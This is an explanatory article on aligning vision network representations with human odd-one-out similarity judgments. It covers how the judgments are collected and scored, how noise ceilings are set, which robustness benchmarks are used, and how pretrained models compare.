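# Whether aligning network representations with human similarity judgments improves robustness

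## What it means to align a network with human similarity judgments

Aligning a vision network with human similarity judgments means changing the network so that it represents images as similar when people judge them to be similar. The judgments mostly come from the odd-one-out task, in which a person sees three pictures and picks the one least like the other two. Psychologists have used this task for decades to study how people organise objects in their minds. Machine-learning researchers adopted it because networks that label photographs very accurately often give different answers from people, and because some researchers suspect that this disagreement is linked to the same networks' frequent failures on pictures unlike those they were trained on.

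Asked to pick the odd one out from a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people choose the starfish, but most vision models choose the cat. Lampinen and Greff (2025) report this in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, a Google DeepMind article, and attribute the models' choice to superficial features such as background colour and texture. People and models agree on some other triplets, such as a tapir, a sheep and a birthday cake, where everyone picks the cake. Given lemons, a red telephone booth and a gazelle, people disagree among themselves, so a model's answer cannot count as a clear mistake.

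Researchers infer a network's odd one out from its representations of the images. Each representation is a vector of numbers, usually taken from a late layer. A mid-sized vision transformer, the type of network behind most current vision models, yields 768 numbers per image. Researchers compute how similar each pair of vectors is, find the closest pair, and call the remaining image the network's odd one out. The simplest measure is the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, so it depends only on their directions. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, used cosine similarity because it nearly always matched human answers at least as well as the dot product did.

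In a made-up example, a network represents each image with two numbers. The first measures how much the object looks like a furry mammal, and the second measures how much of a certain background colour the picture contains. The fox is (1, 3), the starfish (0, 3) and the cat (2, 0). The cosine is 0.95 between fox and starfish, 0.32 between fox and cat, and zero between starfish and cat, so the cat is the odd one out. If the first number is multiplied by four in all three images, the cosine becomes 0.8 between fox and cat and 0.6 between fox and starfish, so the starfish becomes the odd one out. The multiplication changes the weight of one kind of information without adding or removing any. The simplest alignment methods do much the same in hundreds of dimensions, using human answers to determine which directions to stretch and which to shrink.

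The stretching mostly changes global structure, which is the arrangement of broad categories such as animals and tools. Local structure concerns nearest neighbours, such as whether two pictures of tabby cats lie close together. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) explain in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* that ordinary training objectives directly affect local structure but hardly affect global structure. A classifier with 1,000 classes needs representations in which a flat boundary can separate each class from the rest, but the classes can sit anywhere relative to one another, so tabby cats need not be closer to other cats than to raccoons. Contrastive training, which pulls related items together and pushes unrelated ones apart, also does little to determine global structure, because once a cluster is far enough from everything else, its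 exact position barely affects the training loss. Networks still learn some global structure, and ImageNet classifiers roughly cluster their classes into larger groups, but there is no particular reason to expect that structure to be a good one.

This kind of agreement is called representational alignment, which *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) defines as the degree to which the internal representations of two or more systems agree. Whether an AI system pursues the goals its makers intended is a separate question, though it is also called alignment. The survey distinguishes measuring representational alignment from increasing it, which matters for any claim about benefits. Some networks agree with people fairly well without being trained to. If those networks are also robust, the cause may be their training data or size, so training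 another network to agree more with human judgments would not necessarily make it robust too.

Three techniques are common in this work. Fine-tuning trains an already trained network further on new data, which changes its internal weights. A linear probe leaves the network frozen and trains only a linear classifier on its representations, to test what they contain. In distillation, a student network learns to match the outputs of a teacher network. AligNet, a 2025 method, uses distillation to transfer humanlike similarity from an aligned teacher to other models. Muttenthaler and colleagues used "linear probing" differently in 2022, to mean learning a linear map that makes a network's odd-one-out choices agree with people's.

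### Three things called robustness

Papers use the word "robustness" for at least three quantities.

Accuracy under natural distribution shift is a classifier's accuracy on unaltered images that differ systematically from its training images. The objects may appear in unusual places or at unusual angles, or they may belong to subtypes missing from the training images.

Accuracy under image corruption is a different measurement. Software adds noise, blur, fog or compression artifacts to ordinary test images, and researchers test every model on the same corrupted images.

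To test resistance to adversarial perturbations, an attacker starts from an image x that the model classifies correctly and searches for a change δ, no larger than some limit ε, that makes the model misclassify x + δ. If ε is small enough, a person may see no difference. The score depends on the search as well as on the model, since a weak attack makes almost any model look robust. It also depends on which model the attacker used to compute the perturbations. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) cites a finding by Su and colleagues that most such perturbations transfer only to models of the same family. Withstanding perturbations computed for some other network is therefore weak evidence that an aligned network is robust.

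### The test sets

Most of the test sets build on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs and 50,000 validation images in 1,000 classes.

ImageNet-V2 is the mildest of these tests. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected 10,000 new images by repeating the original process as closely as they could, including the photo-sharing site, the upload dates and the instructions to annotators. Classifiers of the time were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new images than on the old ones. However, the ranking of the models hardly changed, and each point gained on the old images went with a gain of about 1.1 points on the new ones. Engstrom and colleagues later estimated that the true drop was below 3.6 points. Researchers disagree about whether ImageNet-V2 is a distribution shift at all, and *Can Biases in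 ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) classes it as an in-distribution test, along with the ordinary validation set. A gain on ImageNet-V2 alone is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

The 7,500 images in ImageNet-A are called "natural adversarial examples", which is misleading because they are unaltered photographs and are adversarial only in how they were selected. Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded pictures for 200 ImageNet classes and discarded every picture that a standard network, ResNet-50, classified correctly on any of ten crops or for which it gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. They then picked clear, single-object images by hand from the rest. For dragonflies, the network filter reduced 81,413 pictures to 8,925, a step that kept any one confusion from dominating reduced these to 1,452, and the final selection left 80. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate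 human accuracy on the full set at about 90%. DenseNet-121, which was not used in the filtering, scored about 2%.

ImageNet-R contains renditions of objects, such as sketches, sculptures and drawings, which mostly keep the objects' shapes but lose their photographic texture. Researchers class it as a natural distribution shift because the images have not been corrupted or adversarially altered.

*Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) describes how crowdworkers took the pictures in ObjectNet. Their instructions controlled background, rotation and viewpoint so that a classifier cannot rely on objects appearing in their usual setting and pose.

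ImageNet-C is the standard corruption test. According to *RobustART* (2021), it applies 15 types of corruption from four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts) to the ImageNet validation images, each at five levels of severity. Scores from different papers are not always comparable. Some authors count 19 corruptions instead of 15. The original protocol also reports error relative to that of AlexNet, an early network, so lower scores are better, whereas *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* and others report average accuracy, where higher is better.

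BREEDS, by Santurkar, Tsipras and Madry, is a narrower test of whether a classifier recognizes subtypes it wasn't trained on. It groups ImageNet classes into broad superclasses with the help of WordNet, a database of word meanings arranged as a tree, then splits the subtypes within each superclass between training and test. A classifier might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and Schnauzers and be tested on poodles and German shepherds. The four versions are Entity-13, which has 13 very broad superclasses with 20 subtypes each, Entity-30, which has 30 somewhat narrower ones with eight each, Living-17 and Nonliving-26. When researchers use BREEDS with a linear probe on a network pretrained on ImageNet, the network has already been trained on labeled poodles. The test subtypes are then new only to the probe, so the test measures whether the frozen representations group all dogs together.

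Results on these sets can conflict even where the sets nominally test the same thing, so calling a network "more robust" means little without naming the test. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images, is the usual defence against perturbations, but Hendrycks and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy on ImageNet-A. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a comparison from a survey by Liu and colleagues that covers two sets of unperturbed images. An adversarially trained vision transformer scored lower than the ordinary version on ImageNet-A (8.8% against 11.3%) but higher on ImageNet-R (50.7% against 32.8%).

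### Why alignment might help, and why it might not

Alignment might improve robustness by grouping images by the kind of thing they show, even when they differ in appearance. In an ordinary classifier that Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues examined, lizards lay close to some plants and fruits, with which they share texture, colour or background. A linear probe trained on this network to recognise animals, using mammals and birds as examples, will tend to exclude lizards along with the plants. If the network instead places lizards near other animals, the same probe has a good chance of classifying them correctly, even with no lizards in its training examples. Alignment may also help when the pictures change. A network that groups lizards with leaves because both are green and finely patterned relies on a cue that may stop being informative in new pictures, such as one of a lizard on bare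 rock, while a network that groups lizards with animals may still classify them correctly.

Many errors on ImageNet-A look like this. Hendrycks and colleagues found classifiers that associated hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, snow with shovels, and wood with nails. When people ignore the background in the fox, starfish and cat triplet, their judgments provide roughly the correction that such a classifier needs. These judgments also cover relations that the training labels don't specify. For example, labeling a picture "lizard" doesn't indicate that a lizard has more in common with a fox than with a fern.

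The odd-one-out data, however, contain no direct information about which changes to an image a network should ignore. The largest collection uses pictures from THINGS, a database of natural photographs centered on 1,854 kinds of concrete, easily named objects. Nobody in these experiments judged a blurred fox, or a fox with a computed perturbation. In a separate line of research, people do compare a picture with distorted versions of itself. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues point out that intermediate layers of small networks match those judgments best, whereas the final layers match the odd-one-out answers best. It is therefore doubtful that training a network to match one kind of judgment would also make it match the other.

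Rearranging the last layer's output also cannot recover image information that noise has already scrambled in the early layers. It could still help by shrinking the representations along the directions in which noise pushes them, but human judgments of clean images would single out those directions only by luck. Fine-tuning the whole network loosens this limit because it changes the early layers too, although the judgments it learns from are still about clean images. An adversarial attacker can compute a new perturbation for any new arrangement of categories, and needs only to push one image across one boundary.

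People judge similarity partly by texture and colour, so even the lizard argument is wrong to treat human similarity as only a matter of what things are. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues cite experiments in which similarity judgments drew on a mixture of meaning, texture, shape and colour. And because the triplets in the big collection are drawn at random from very different kinds of object, the answers mostly concern broad categories. They give little information about how to tell a lynx from a Persian cat, one of the confusions so common in the raw material for ImageNet-A that its makers had to cap it.

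Neither argument is conclusive, and Sucholutsky and colleagues still list the effect of representational alignment on behaviour as an open problem. The arguments lead to different predictions for different test sets. If the lizard argument is right, the gains should be clearest on BREEDS, where success depends on grouping subtypes together, and should appear to some extent on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, where background and pose mislead. The prediction for ImageNet-R is unclear, since a sketch of a lizard keeps the animal's shape but looks nothing like the photographs people judged. We have little reason to expect the judgments themselves to improve results on ImageNet-C or under adversarial attack, and if a gain does appear there, the first explanation to check is something else in the training.

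## Collecting similarity judgments and scoring a model against them

Besides the odd-one-out task, psychologists measure which pictures people find similar by asking them to rate similarity numerically, arrange pictures on a screen, or choose the best matches for a given picture. These tasks differ in how many images they can cover and in how much they reveal about global and local structure, so a network's score depends partly on which task was used to collect the human data.

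### Four collection tasks

In the most direct task, people rate how similar two pictures are. Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2018), in *Evaluating (and Improving) the Correspondence Between Deep Neural Networks and Human Representations*, collected ratings from 0 ("not similar at all") to 10 ("very similar") for six sets of 120 photographs: animals, automobiles, fruits, furniture, vegetables and a mixed set. Ten people rated each of the 7,140 pairs in each set, for a total of 428,400 ratings. Averaging the ratings for each pair gives a complete similarity table for each set. Five of the six sets cover a single category each, so most of the tables describe fairly local structure.

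The main drawback of rating pairs is that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of images. At ten ratings per pair, the 1,854 objects in THINGS would need about 17 million ratings. People also struggle to score pairs consistently, so *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (Wang, Nitzan and colleagues, 2026) used comparisons instead.

Arranging pictures is faster. A person drags them around a circular area on a screen so that similar ones lie close together, and a single arrangement of 16 pictures yields 120 distances. *MM-MDS* (Hout, Goldinger and Brady, 2014) used this method to measure similarity within 240 object categories, each with 16 or 17 photographs. However, a flat screen cannot show every pattern of similarity. For example, four pictures may seem equally unlike one another, but four points on a flat surface cannot all be the same distance apart. Repeating the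 task with different selections of pictures eases this limit. In the experiment behind *Disentangling five dimensions of animacy in human brain and behaviour*, participants kept arranging new selections until the results reached a preset level of consistency. Muttenthaler and colleagues later tested AligNet models on arrangement data collected by Cichy and colleagues and by King and colleagues.

The odd-one-out task needs neither a rating scale nor distances on a screen. The third picture affects how people compare the other two. A fox and a cat make an obvious pair when the third picture is a starfish, but the cat may become the odd one out when it is a wolf. If researchers draw the third picture at random from many kinds of object, these effects roughly average out and leave a general measure of similarity. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating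 object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) reports 4.70 million odd-one-out answers from 12,340 people, who worked online with one photograph of each of the 1,854 objects.

Roads and Love (2020) aimed to collect similarity judgments for all 50,000 ImageNet validation images in *Enriching ImageNet with Human Similarity Judgments and Psychological Embeddings*. Participants saw a query image surrounded by eight others and chose the two most similar to it, in order. Each answer gives 13 comparisons, because the first choice ranks above seven images and the second above six. But more than 10³⁶ displays are possible, and most random ones would be nearly useless, because few people have a stable opinion about, for example, whether a banana or an elephant is more like a fire engine.

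Roads and Love therefore chose the displays by active learning. They fitted a model to the answers they had, estimated which new displays would reduce its uncertainty most, collected answers to those and repeated the cycle. To check that people were paying attention, they included a mirror image of the query as an option in four of the 50 displays in each session, and discarded sessions in which the participant missed it too often. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-HSJ, contains 384,277 answers from 5,572 people.

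The average image in ImageNet-HSJ appeared in about 70 displays, whereas the average THINGS photograph appeared in about 7,600 triplets. THINGS therefore gives more precise information about each image, but ImageNet-HSJ covers many more images, including 50 for each class. The ImageNet-HSJ displays were also deliberately not sampled at random, so a network's accuracy on them is not comparable with its accuracy on random THINGS triplets.

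### Filling in the triplets nobody judged

The 1,854 THINGS objects form about 1.06 billion triplets, and the 4.70 million answers amount to 0.44% of that number. Pairs are covered much better, because Hebart and colleagues balanced the random draw so that each pair appeared about eight times on average. Eight answers, mostly with different third objects, are still too few to estimate a pair's similarity on their own. Researchers therefore use all the answers at once to fit an embedding, which assigns a vector to each object.

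The best-known method, SPoSE (sparse positive similarity embedding), starts with 90 random numbers for each object. For every judged triplet, the program computes the dot products of the three pairs of vectors, converts them into probabilities, and adjusts the vectors to make the human answer more probable. The numbers can't be negative, and a penalty on their size pushes most of them towards zero, so each object ends up with only a few large ones. People can usually tell what a dimension stands for, such as animals, tools or colourful things, by looking at the objects that score highest on it. With the full dataset, 66 dimensions remained. That leaves about 122,000 numbers to estimate from 4.1 million training answers. Such a small share of the triplets is enough because there are more than 30 answers per number.

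*VICE* (Muttenthaler, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) replaces each number in the embedding with a mean and a standard deviation, so that each entry also has a measure of certainty. It keeps a dimension only if more than five objects have entries confidently above zero. On an earlier THINGS dataset of about 1.5 million answers, VICE and SPoSE predicted held-out answers equally well (63.8% and 63.7%), but VICE needed fewer dimensions. With only 5% of the training data, SPoSE scored barely above chance and VICE did much better, so VICE is the safer choice for a small study.

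The same paper gives a worst-case formula for how many answers to collect:

n ≥ (m · d · ln(k + 1) + ln(1/δ)) / (2ε²)

Here m is the number of objects, d is the number of dimensions, and k + 1 is the number of values each entry can take after rounding. With this many answers, the error rate on new triplets exceeds the error rate on the training triplets by less than ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,854 objects, 44 dimensions, five possible values, δ = 0.001 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 6.6 million answers. In practice 1.5 million were enough to come close to the best attainable accuracy, so the bound is very conservative. It shows that, for a fixed number of dimensions, the number of answers required grows in proportion to the number of objects, even though the number of triplets grows with the cube of the number of objects.

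Hebart and colleagues report that tripling the THINGS data barely changed overall accuracy, which was 64.6% for the embedding fitted to the original 1.46 million answers and 64.1% for the one fitted to the full set. The extra data did improve predictions of similarity within categories such as animals or vehicles, for seven of the eight existing sets of human ratings they tested. They suggest that future data collection should focus on similarity within categories and differences between people, among other things.

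*Revealing Key Dimensions Underlying the Recognition of Dynamic Human Actions* reports a test of whether the dimensions of a SPoSE embedding of action videos are products of the fitting procedure. Twenty-one people who knew nothing about the embedding rated 20 videos on its 28 dimensions. Similarities computed from their ratings correlated at 0.78 with those from the embedding, so people can at least recognise and use the dimensions. Triplets have also proved useful for things other than objects. *Core dimensions of human material perception* describes 36 dimensions fitted to 1.8 million judgments of photographs of materials.

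These embeddings are lookup tables with vectors only for photographs that people judged, so applying the judgments to new images requires a network. They also describe the average judgments of a particular group. The participants behind the VICE embedding were American users of Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks, and Muttenthaler and colleagues point out that a chef might classify food differently.

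### Levels: separating coarse from fine judgments

Random THINGS triplets reveal little about fine distinctions, so Muttenthaler and colleagues collected a separate dataset, Levels, from 473 people. It consists of three types of odd-one-out triplets. Coarse-grained triplets contain images from broadly different categories. Fine-grained triplets stay within one category and depend on subtle differences. Class-boundary triplets test whether a person or a model can tell where one category ends and another begins.

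Muttenthaler and colleagues had several people judge each triplet and measured their agreement at each level. Agreement was 61.9% for coarse-grained triplets, 65.9% for fine-grained ones and 89.2% at class boundaries. Agreement on coarse-grained triplets may be low because people can reasonably pair three objects in different ways when the objects have little in common. A single average over the three levels would hide these differences, and a network can do well at class boundaries simply because it learned to classify.

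### Scoring one triplet

Suppose a network's dot products are 2.0 for the fox and the cat, 0.5 for the fox and the starfish, and 0.4 for the starfish and the cat. The softmax function turns these into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total. The three powers are 7.39, 1.65 and 1.49, which add up to 10.53, so the probabilities are about 0.70, 0.16 and 0.14. The fox and the cat are the most similar pair, which leaves the starfish as the odd one out. If the person also chose the starfish, the network gets the triplet right. Odd-one-out accuracy is the share of triplets the network gets right.

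Unlike accuracy, the training loss depends on how confident the network is. If the person chose the starfish, the loss is −ln 0.70, or about 0.35. If the person chose the cat, which leaves the fox and the starfish as the pair, the loss is −ln 0.157, or about 1.85.

These values depend on the temperature, a number that divides the similarities before the softmax. A temperature of 0.5 changes the probabilities to 0.92, 0.05 and 0.04 and leaves the network's choice the same. Accuracy does not depend on the temperature, but anyone comparing losses or probabilities across papers has to check it.

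Levels also records how long people took to answer, which allows another test of confidence. Muttenthaler and colleagues use response time as a proxy for uncertainty and compare it with the entropy of the network's three similarities, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread. Entropy is zero when one pair has all the probability and at most about 1.10, when all three are equal. In the example it is 0.82. If a network is uncertain about the same triplets as people, entropy and response time should rise together. For unaligned networks on coarse-grained triplets, the correlation was only between −0.01 and 0.18.

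### Noise ceilings, and why models can exceed them

Suppose people split over the fox, starfish and cat in the same proportions as the network's probabilities, with 70% choosing the starfish, 16% the cat and 14% the fox. A model that gives everyone the same answer can match at most 70% of these people. The noise ceiling is the average of this maximum over many triplets.

Hebart and colleagues estimated the noise ceiling with three sets of 1,000 triplets, collecting 25 or 40 answers to each triplet from different people. For each triplet, they calculated the share of people who gave the most common answer. Averaging these shares gave ceilings from 67.7% to 68.9%. The VICE paper gives 67.3% and the AligNet paper 66.67%. The SPoSE embedding's score of 64.1% covers almost 90% of the distance from chance to the ceiling.

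Hebart and colleagues note that their method slightly overestimates the ceiling, because chance inflates the share of the most common answer in a small sample. If 25 people all answered at random, the most common answer would still average a share of about 43%, well above one third.

Some people also saw the same triplet twice, with at least 16 other triplets in between, and gave the same answer 86.3% of the time. Memory of the first answer may have raised this figure, but the gap between it and the usual 67% ceiling suggests that much of the disagreement in THINGS comes from stable differences between people. That ceiling applies to models that predict a single answer for everyone, so a model fitted to one person's judgments could exceed it when predicting that person's answers.

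A model can also exceed a ceiling because researchers calculated its score and the ceiling differently, as happens with Levels. Muttenthaler and colleagues measure human agreement by comparing one held-out participant's answer with the majority answer of the other participants, then averaging the results. For the fox, starfish and cat, a held-out person would match the majority about 70% of the time. But they score a model against the majority answer, so a model that chooses the starfish gets full marks for that triplet. A model that always chose the majority answer would score 100%, well above the human score.

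AligNet models scored up to 68.6% on the coarse-grained triplets, where human agreement was 61.9%. Their answers were therefore closer to the typical human answer than one person's answers usually are, but the models may not have captured everything in the human data. How impressive a score above human agreement is depends on whether the researchers compared the model with individual answers or with majority votes.

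### Comparing whole tables of similarities

Ratings and arrangements produce a similarity value for every pair of images, and researchers usually compare these values with a network's through representational similarity analysis (RSA). They put the human values in one table and the network's values for the same pairs in another, then correlate the two. Each table includes every pair twice and each image paired with itself, so they use only the entries above the diagonal. For 120 images, this leaves the 7,140 pairs that Peterson and colleagues' participants rated.

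The usual choice is Spearman correlation, which conveniently compares ranks instead of raw values, since a rating from 0 to 10 and a dot product have no common unit. In the example, the network ranks the pairs, from most to least similar, as fox–cat, fox–starfish, starfish–cat. If people rate the same pairs 9, 1 and 3, they put the last two in the opposite order, so the differences in rank, d, are 0, 1 and 1. When there are no ties, Spearman's coefficient for n pairs is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), which here is 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. The network would still get this triplet right, because fox–cat is the most similar pair in both rankings. RSA counts the order of all the pairs, so its score can differ from triplet accuracy even when both come from the same judgments.

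Peterson and colleagues instead report the share of variance in the human ratings that a network's similarities explain, so their results are not directly comparable with Spearman correlations. Before any alignment, VGG, their best network, explained 58% of the variance for animals but only 19% for furniture. The human ratings were also less reliable for furniture (0.65) than for animals (0.90), so part of the gap reflects noisier data.

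RSA on a mixed set of images mainly measures global structure. If half the images show animals and half show tools, a network can get a high correlation by separating the two groups, even if it arranges the animals badly. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) classes RSA as a global metric because it uses the distances among all the images. Mutual k-nearest neighbours is a local alternative that checks whether each image has the same closest neighbours in both sets of representations. The paper recommends combining complementary metrics. Combining them makes sense for alignment work too, because training on broad human categories could raise an RSA score while disturbing the neighbourhoods that a classifier uses to separate similar classes.

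### The layer and the similarity measure

Each layer of a network represents the same image differently, and the choice of layer can change the result considerably. Peterson and colleagues tested each layer of AlexNet after fitting weights to its features. In all six sets of images, agreement with human ratings rose with depth, peaked at the last hidden layer and fell at the final outputs, which are probabilities for the network's 1,000 classes. Comparing one network's last hidden layer with another's class probabilities would therefore partly measure the choice of layer. Trying every layer of one network but only one layer of another is also unfair, because the best of many scores is likely to be higher by luck.

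The similarity measure can also change which item is the odd one out. If the fox is (2, 1), the cat (1, 0) and the starfish (1, 3), the cosine is 0.89 for fox and cat and 0.71 for fox and starfish, so the starfish is the odd one out. The dot products for the same pairs are 2 and 5, which makes the cat the odd one out, because the dot product increases with vector length and the starfish has the longest vector. The effect seems to be small in real networks. Peterson and colleagues got essentially identical results from dot products and from Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between vectors. Fixing the measure before looking at the results prevents researchers from choosing the most flattering one.

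### Alignment metrics disagree with each other

A high odd-one-out score does not make a network humanlike in other respects. Ahlert, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?*, examined this with Brain-Score, a benchmark that compares networks with primate brain recordings and with the behaviour of people and monkeys. They correlated the rankings that different metrics gave the same networks. Across 80 networks and 69 metrics, the average correlation was only 0.198, and some pairs of metrics correlated negatively.

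Ahlert and colleagues could add odd-one-out scores for 42 networks. These scores correlated more strongly with similarity to V1, the first visual area of the cortex, than with the other measures of behaviour or with similarity to later visual areas. This is surprising because V1 mostly responds to simple features such as edges, while odd-one-out answers depend heavily on what the objects are. They caution that the correlations varied a lot, and 42 networks is a small sample for so many comparisons, so the link with V1 may not hold up. The weak relation to other behaviour matters more here, because some of those behavioural metrics test whether networks and people make mistakes on the same corrupted images. Odd-one-out accuracy is therefore a poor substitute for testing a network on degraded images.

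Averaging the metrics does not settle which network is "more human-aligned", because the answer may depend on how they are combined. Brain-Score took the mean of neural and behavioural scores, and its top two networks overall ranked only 71st and 75th on the neural part. When Ahlert and colleagues averaged ranks instead of scores, the new ordering had a correlation of only 0.47 with the original.

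By contrast, *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (2024) reports that, across a broad range of conditions, networks that behave alike usually also have similar representations. However, these comparisons were all between machines. Networks trained on similar data with similar methods may well agree in both behavior and representation, but the same need not be true of a network and a person.

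### Judgments change with context

If a network represents each image with a fixed vector, the similarity between any two images is also fixed, but people's similarity judgments change with what else they are looking at. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of choosing the odd one out from a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. A network without context pairs the two vehicles and picks the dog. When people saw a deer as context, they picked the canoe, because the horse now mattered more than the cart.

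Born and colleagues built their triplets from ImageNet-HSJ. Each triplet combines the two images that a participant chose as most similar to the query with one of the six rejected images, which they treated as the odd one out. One display therefore yields six triplets, all with the query as context. After removing triplets in which two images shared an ImageNet class, they trained on about one million triplets and tested on 125,710.

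Their model first applies a learned linear map to each image vector, adds a constant, and scales the result to length one, regardless of context. A second small network then takes the vector of the context image c and produces a matrix B_c with 16 or 32 rows. The similarity of images i and j is x_iᵀ B_cᵀ B_c x_j, the dot product of the two vectors after B_c has transformed them. The stretching therefore depends on the context instead of being the same for every triplet.

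They tested this on DINOv2, which learned from images without labels; SigLIP, which learned from images with text; and ViT, a supervised classifier. They also tested the version of each that AligNet had already aligned with human judgments. The table gives odd-one-out accuracy for the unmodified network, for the linear map alone, and for the full model with context.

| Network | Unmodified | Map without context | Map with context |
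|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, original | 53.6% | 59.0% | 65.7% |
| DINOv2, aligned | 57.7% | 59.8% | 68.7% |
| SigLIP, original | 47.1% | 58.2% | 68.2% |
| SigLIP, aligned | 57.1% | 59.5% | 68.5% |
| ViT, original | 38.6% | 46.0% | 53.9% |
| ViT, aligned | 57.9% | 58.5% | 67.2% |

Context added 6.7 to 10 percentage points in every case. The abstract's "up to a 15% improvement" is a relative figure, but the paper's table has relative gains of up to 17.4%. Some of the differences in the statistical appendix also don't match the table. For the original DINOv2, the appendix gives a gain from context of 8.1 points, whereas the table implies 6.7. These discrepancies don't change the direction of the result.

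The gain is probably due in part to how the triplets were made. Participants had chosen the images most similar to a query, not the odd one out, so a model that isn't given the query lacks part of the question and should do worse. Born and colleagues acknowledge that their conversion assumes the two chosen images are more similar to each other than to the rejected one, which the original task did not require. For instance, someone might match a beer bottle with a soda bottle because of its shape and with cigarettes because both are for adults, though soda and cigarettes have little in common. The results still show that context carries a lot of usable information, most of which even the aligned networks had left out.

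### Judgments change with the aspect people consider

Two pictures can have the same colours but different subjects, so similarity judgments also depend on which aspect people compare. Wang and colleagues collected odd-one-out judgments in which each question named an aspect, such as lighting, pose, background or "overall" similarity. They used text-to-image models to create three variations on a prompt that differed in several ways at once. Language models and vision-language models, which process both images and text, proposed the aspects. Five people then judged each combination of triplet and aspect, and Wang and colleagues dropped a combination if at least three of them answered "can't tell". The dataset contains 24,342 triplets, 257,391 combinations and just over a million votes.

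Wang and colleagues scored each model by the chance that a randomly chosen person agrees with its answer. The similarity metric LPIPS scored 46.2%, and DreamSim, a metric trained on the NIGHTS dataset of human judgments, scored 50.5%. Both give the same answer regardless of which aspect of similarity is being judged. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which received the question as input, scored 58.4%, the best result among existing models. Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned a vision-language model on their own data, and it scored 64.7%.

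They also tested it on images from 17 image-editing, compositing and 3D programs not used in training. People saw a reference image and two outputs, and chose the output closer to the reference in a specified respect. The best existing model fell 15.8 points short of the human figure and theirs fell 10.0 points short, so much of the improvement carried over to new kinds of image.

The human figure of 67.5% on the odd-one-out test measures something different from the THINGS ceiling, although the two values are very close. Wang and colleagues calculated the chance that two answers drawn independently from the votes agree, which is the sum of the squared vote shares. For the fox, starfish and cat, 70% of people chose the starfish and the other two animals got 16% and 14%, so this chance is only about 54%. A model that chooses the starfish still agrees with 70% of people. If five people split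 four to one on every question, the human figure would be 68%, while a model that always chose the majority answer would score 80%. The fine-tuned model's 64.7% is therefore 2.8 points below typical agreement between people, and probably much further below the best possible score.

These results complicate the choice of alignment data. Nobody told the THINGS participants which aspect to consider, so a network aligned with their answers also learns whatever weight they gave to colour and texture. If the main goal is for a network to ignore backgrounds, asking people to compare only the kinds of object shown would probably produce more suitable judgments.

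## Choosing a pretrained model: training data, objective and size

Published networks differ widely in how well they match human similarity judgments, even before any alignment. ImageNet accuracy and parameter count, the usual ways of judging a network, barely predict this match. Training data and objective predict it better, although the evidence is more mixed than the best-known study suggests.

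### The 2022 comparison

In 2022, Muttenthaler and colleagues compared almost 80 pretrained networks. Most were ImageNet classifiers, from AlexNet to recent vision transformers. Some were trained on ImageNet without labels (self-supervised learning), and others, such as CLIP, on images paired with text. The largest vision transformer was ViT-G/14, which Google trained on JFT-3B, its private dataset of about three billion images in roughly 30,000 classes.

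They first measured each unmodified network's accuracy on the THINGS triplets, which they call zero-shot accuracy. They then repeated the analysis with RSA on two sets of arrangement data. Cichy and colleagues had 20 people arrange 118 ImageNet photographs, and King and colleagues had 20 people arrange 144 photographs of 48 kinds of object. Both sets are far smaller than THINGS, but they can be used to check whether a result depends on the odd-one-out task.

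Across all the networks, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and odd-one-out accuracy was only 0.099. To test whether the triplet format explained this, Muttenthaler and colleagues built 50,000 triplets from CIFAR-100, a set of small labelled pictures whose 100 classes belong to 20 broader groups. Each triplet had two pictures from one group and one from another. On these triplets, the correlation with ImageNet accuracy was 0.70. Better classifiers were therefore better at sorting pictures into a fixed set of categories, but they did not judge similarity more like people.

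Published networks usually differ in several ways at once, so Muttenthaler and colleagues also compared groups in which mainly one factor varied. The table shows one pair for each factor.

| What differs | Networks | ImageNet accuracy | Odd-one-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification loss | ResNet-50 with label smoothing / with cosine softmax | 77.6% / 77.9% | 45.8% / 52.8% |
| Self-supervised method | ResNet-50 with SwAV / with MoCo-v2 | 74.9% / 66.4% | 42.3% / 47.9% |
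| Training data | ViT-S/32 on ImageNet / on ImageNet-21K | 72.2% / 72.9% | 40.3% / 46.2% |
| Architecture | Inception-V1 / NASNet-L | 73.6% / 80.8% | 50.4% / 51.7% |
| Size | ViT-B/16 / ViT-L/16 | 77.7% / 75.1% | 38.3% / 37.0% |

The networks in the first pair have the same architecture, the same training images and nearly the same ImageNet accuracy, but their odd-one-out accuracy differs by seven points. One was trained with label smoothing, which trains a classifier to be slightly less than certain of the correct class, and the other with cosine softmax, which makes it compare only the directions of vectors. The two architectures in the table differ by seven points in ImageNet accuracy but by only 1.3 points in odd-one-out accuracy.

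Among the self-supervised networks, MoCo-v2 and SimCLR were trained contrastively, which pulls the representations of altered copies of one image together and pushes those of different images apart. SwAV, Barlow Twins and VICReg were trained without the pushing step. These three classified ImageNet better, but their representations matched human similarity judgments less well. Muttenthaler and colleagues conclude that pushing different images apart improves the match, which is plausible, but the comparison rests on five networks that also differ in other ways.

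The arrangement data gave the same overall picture. Objective and training data had a substantial effect, while architecture and size did not.

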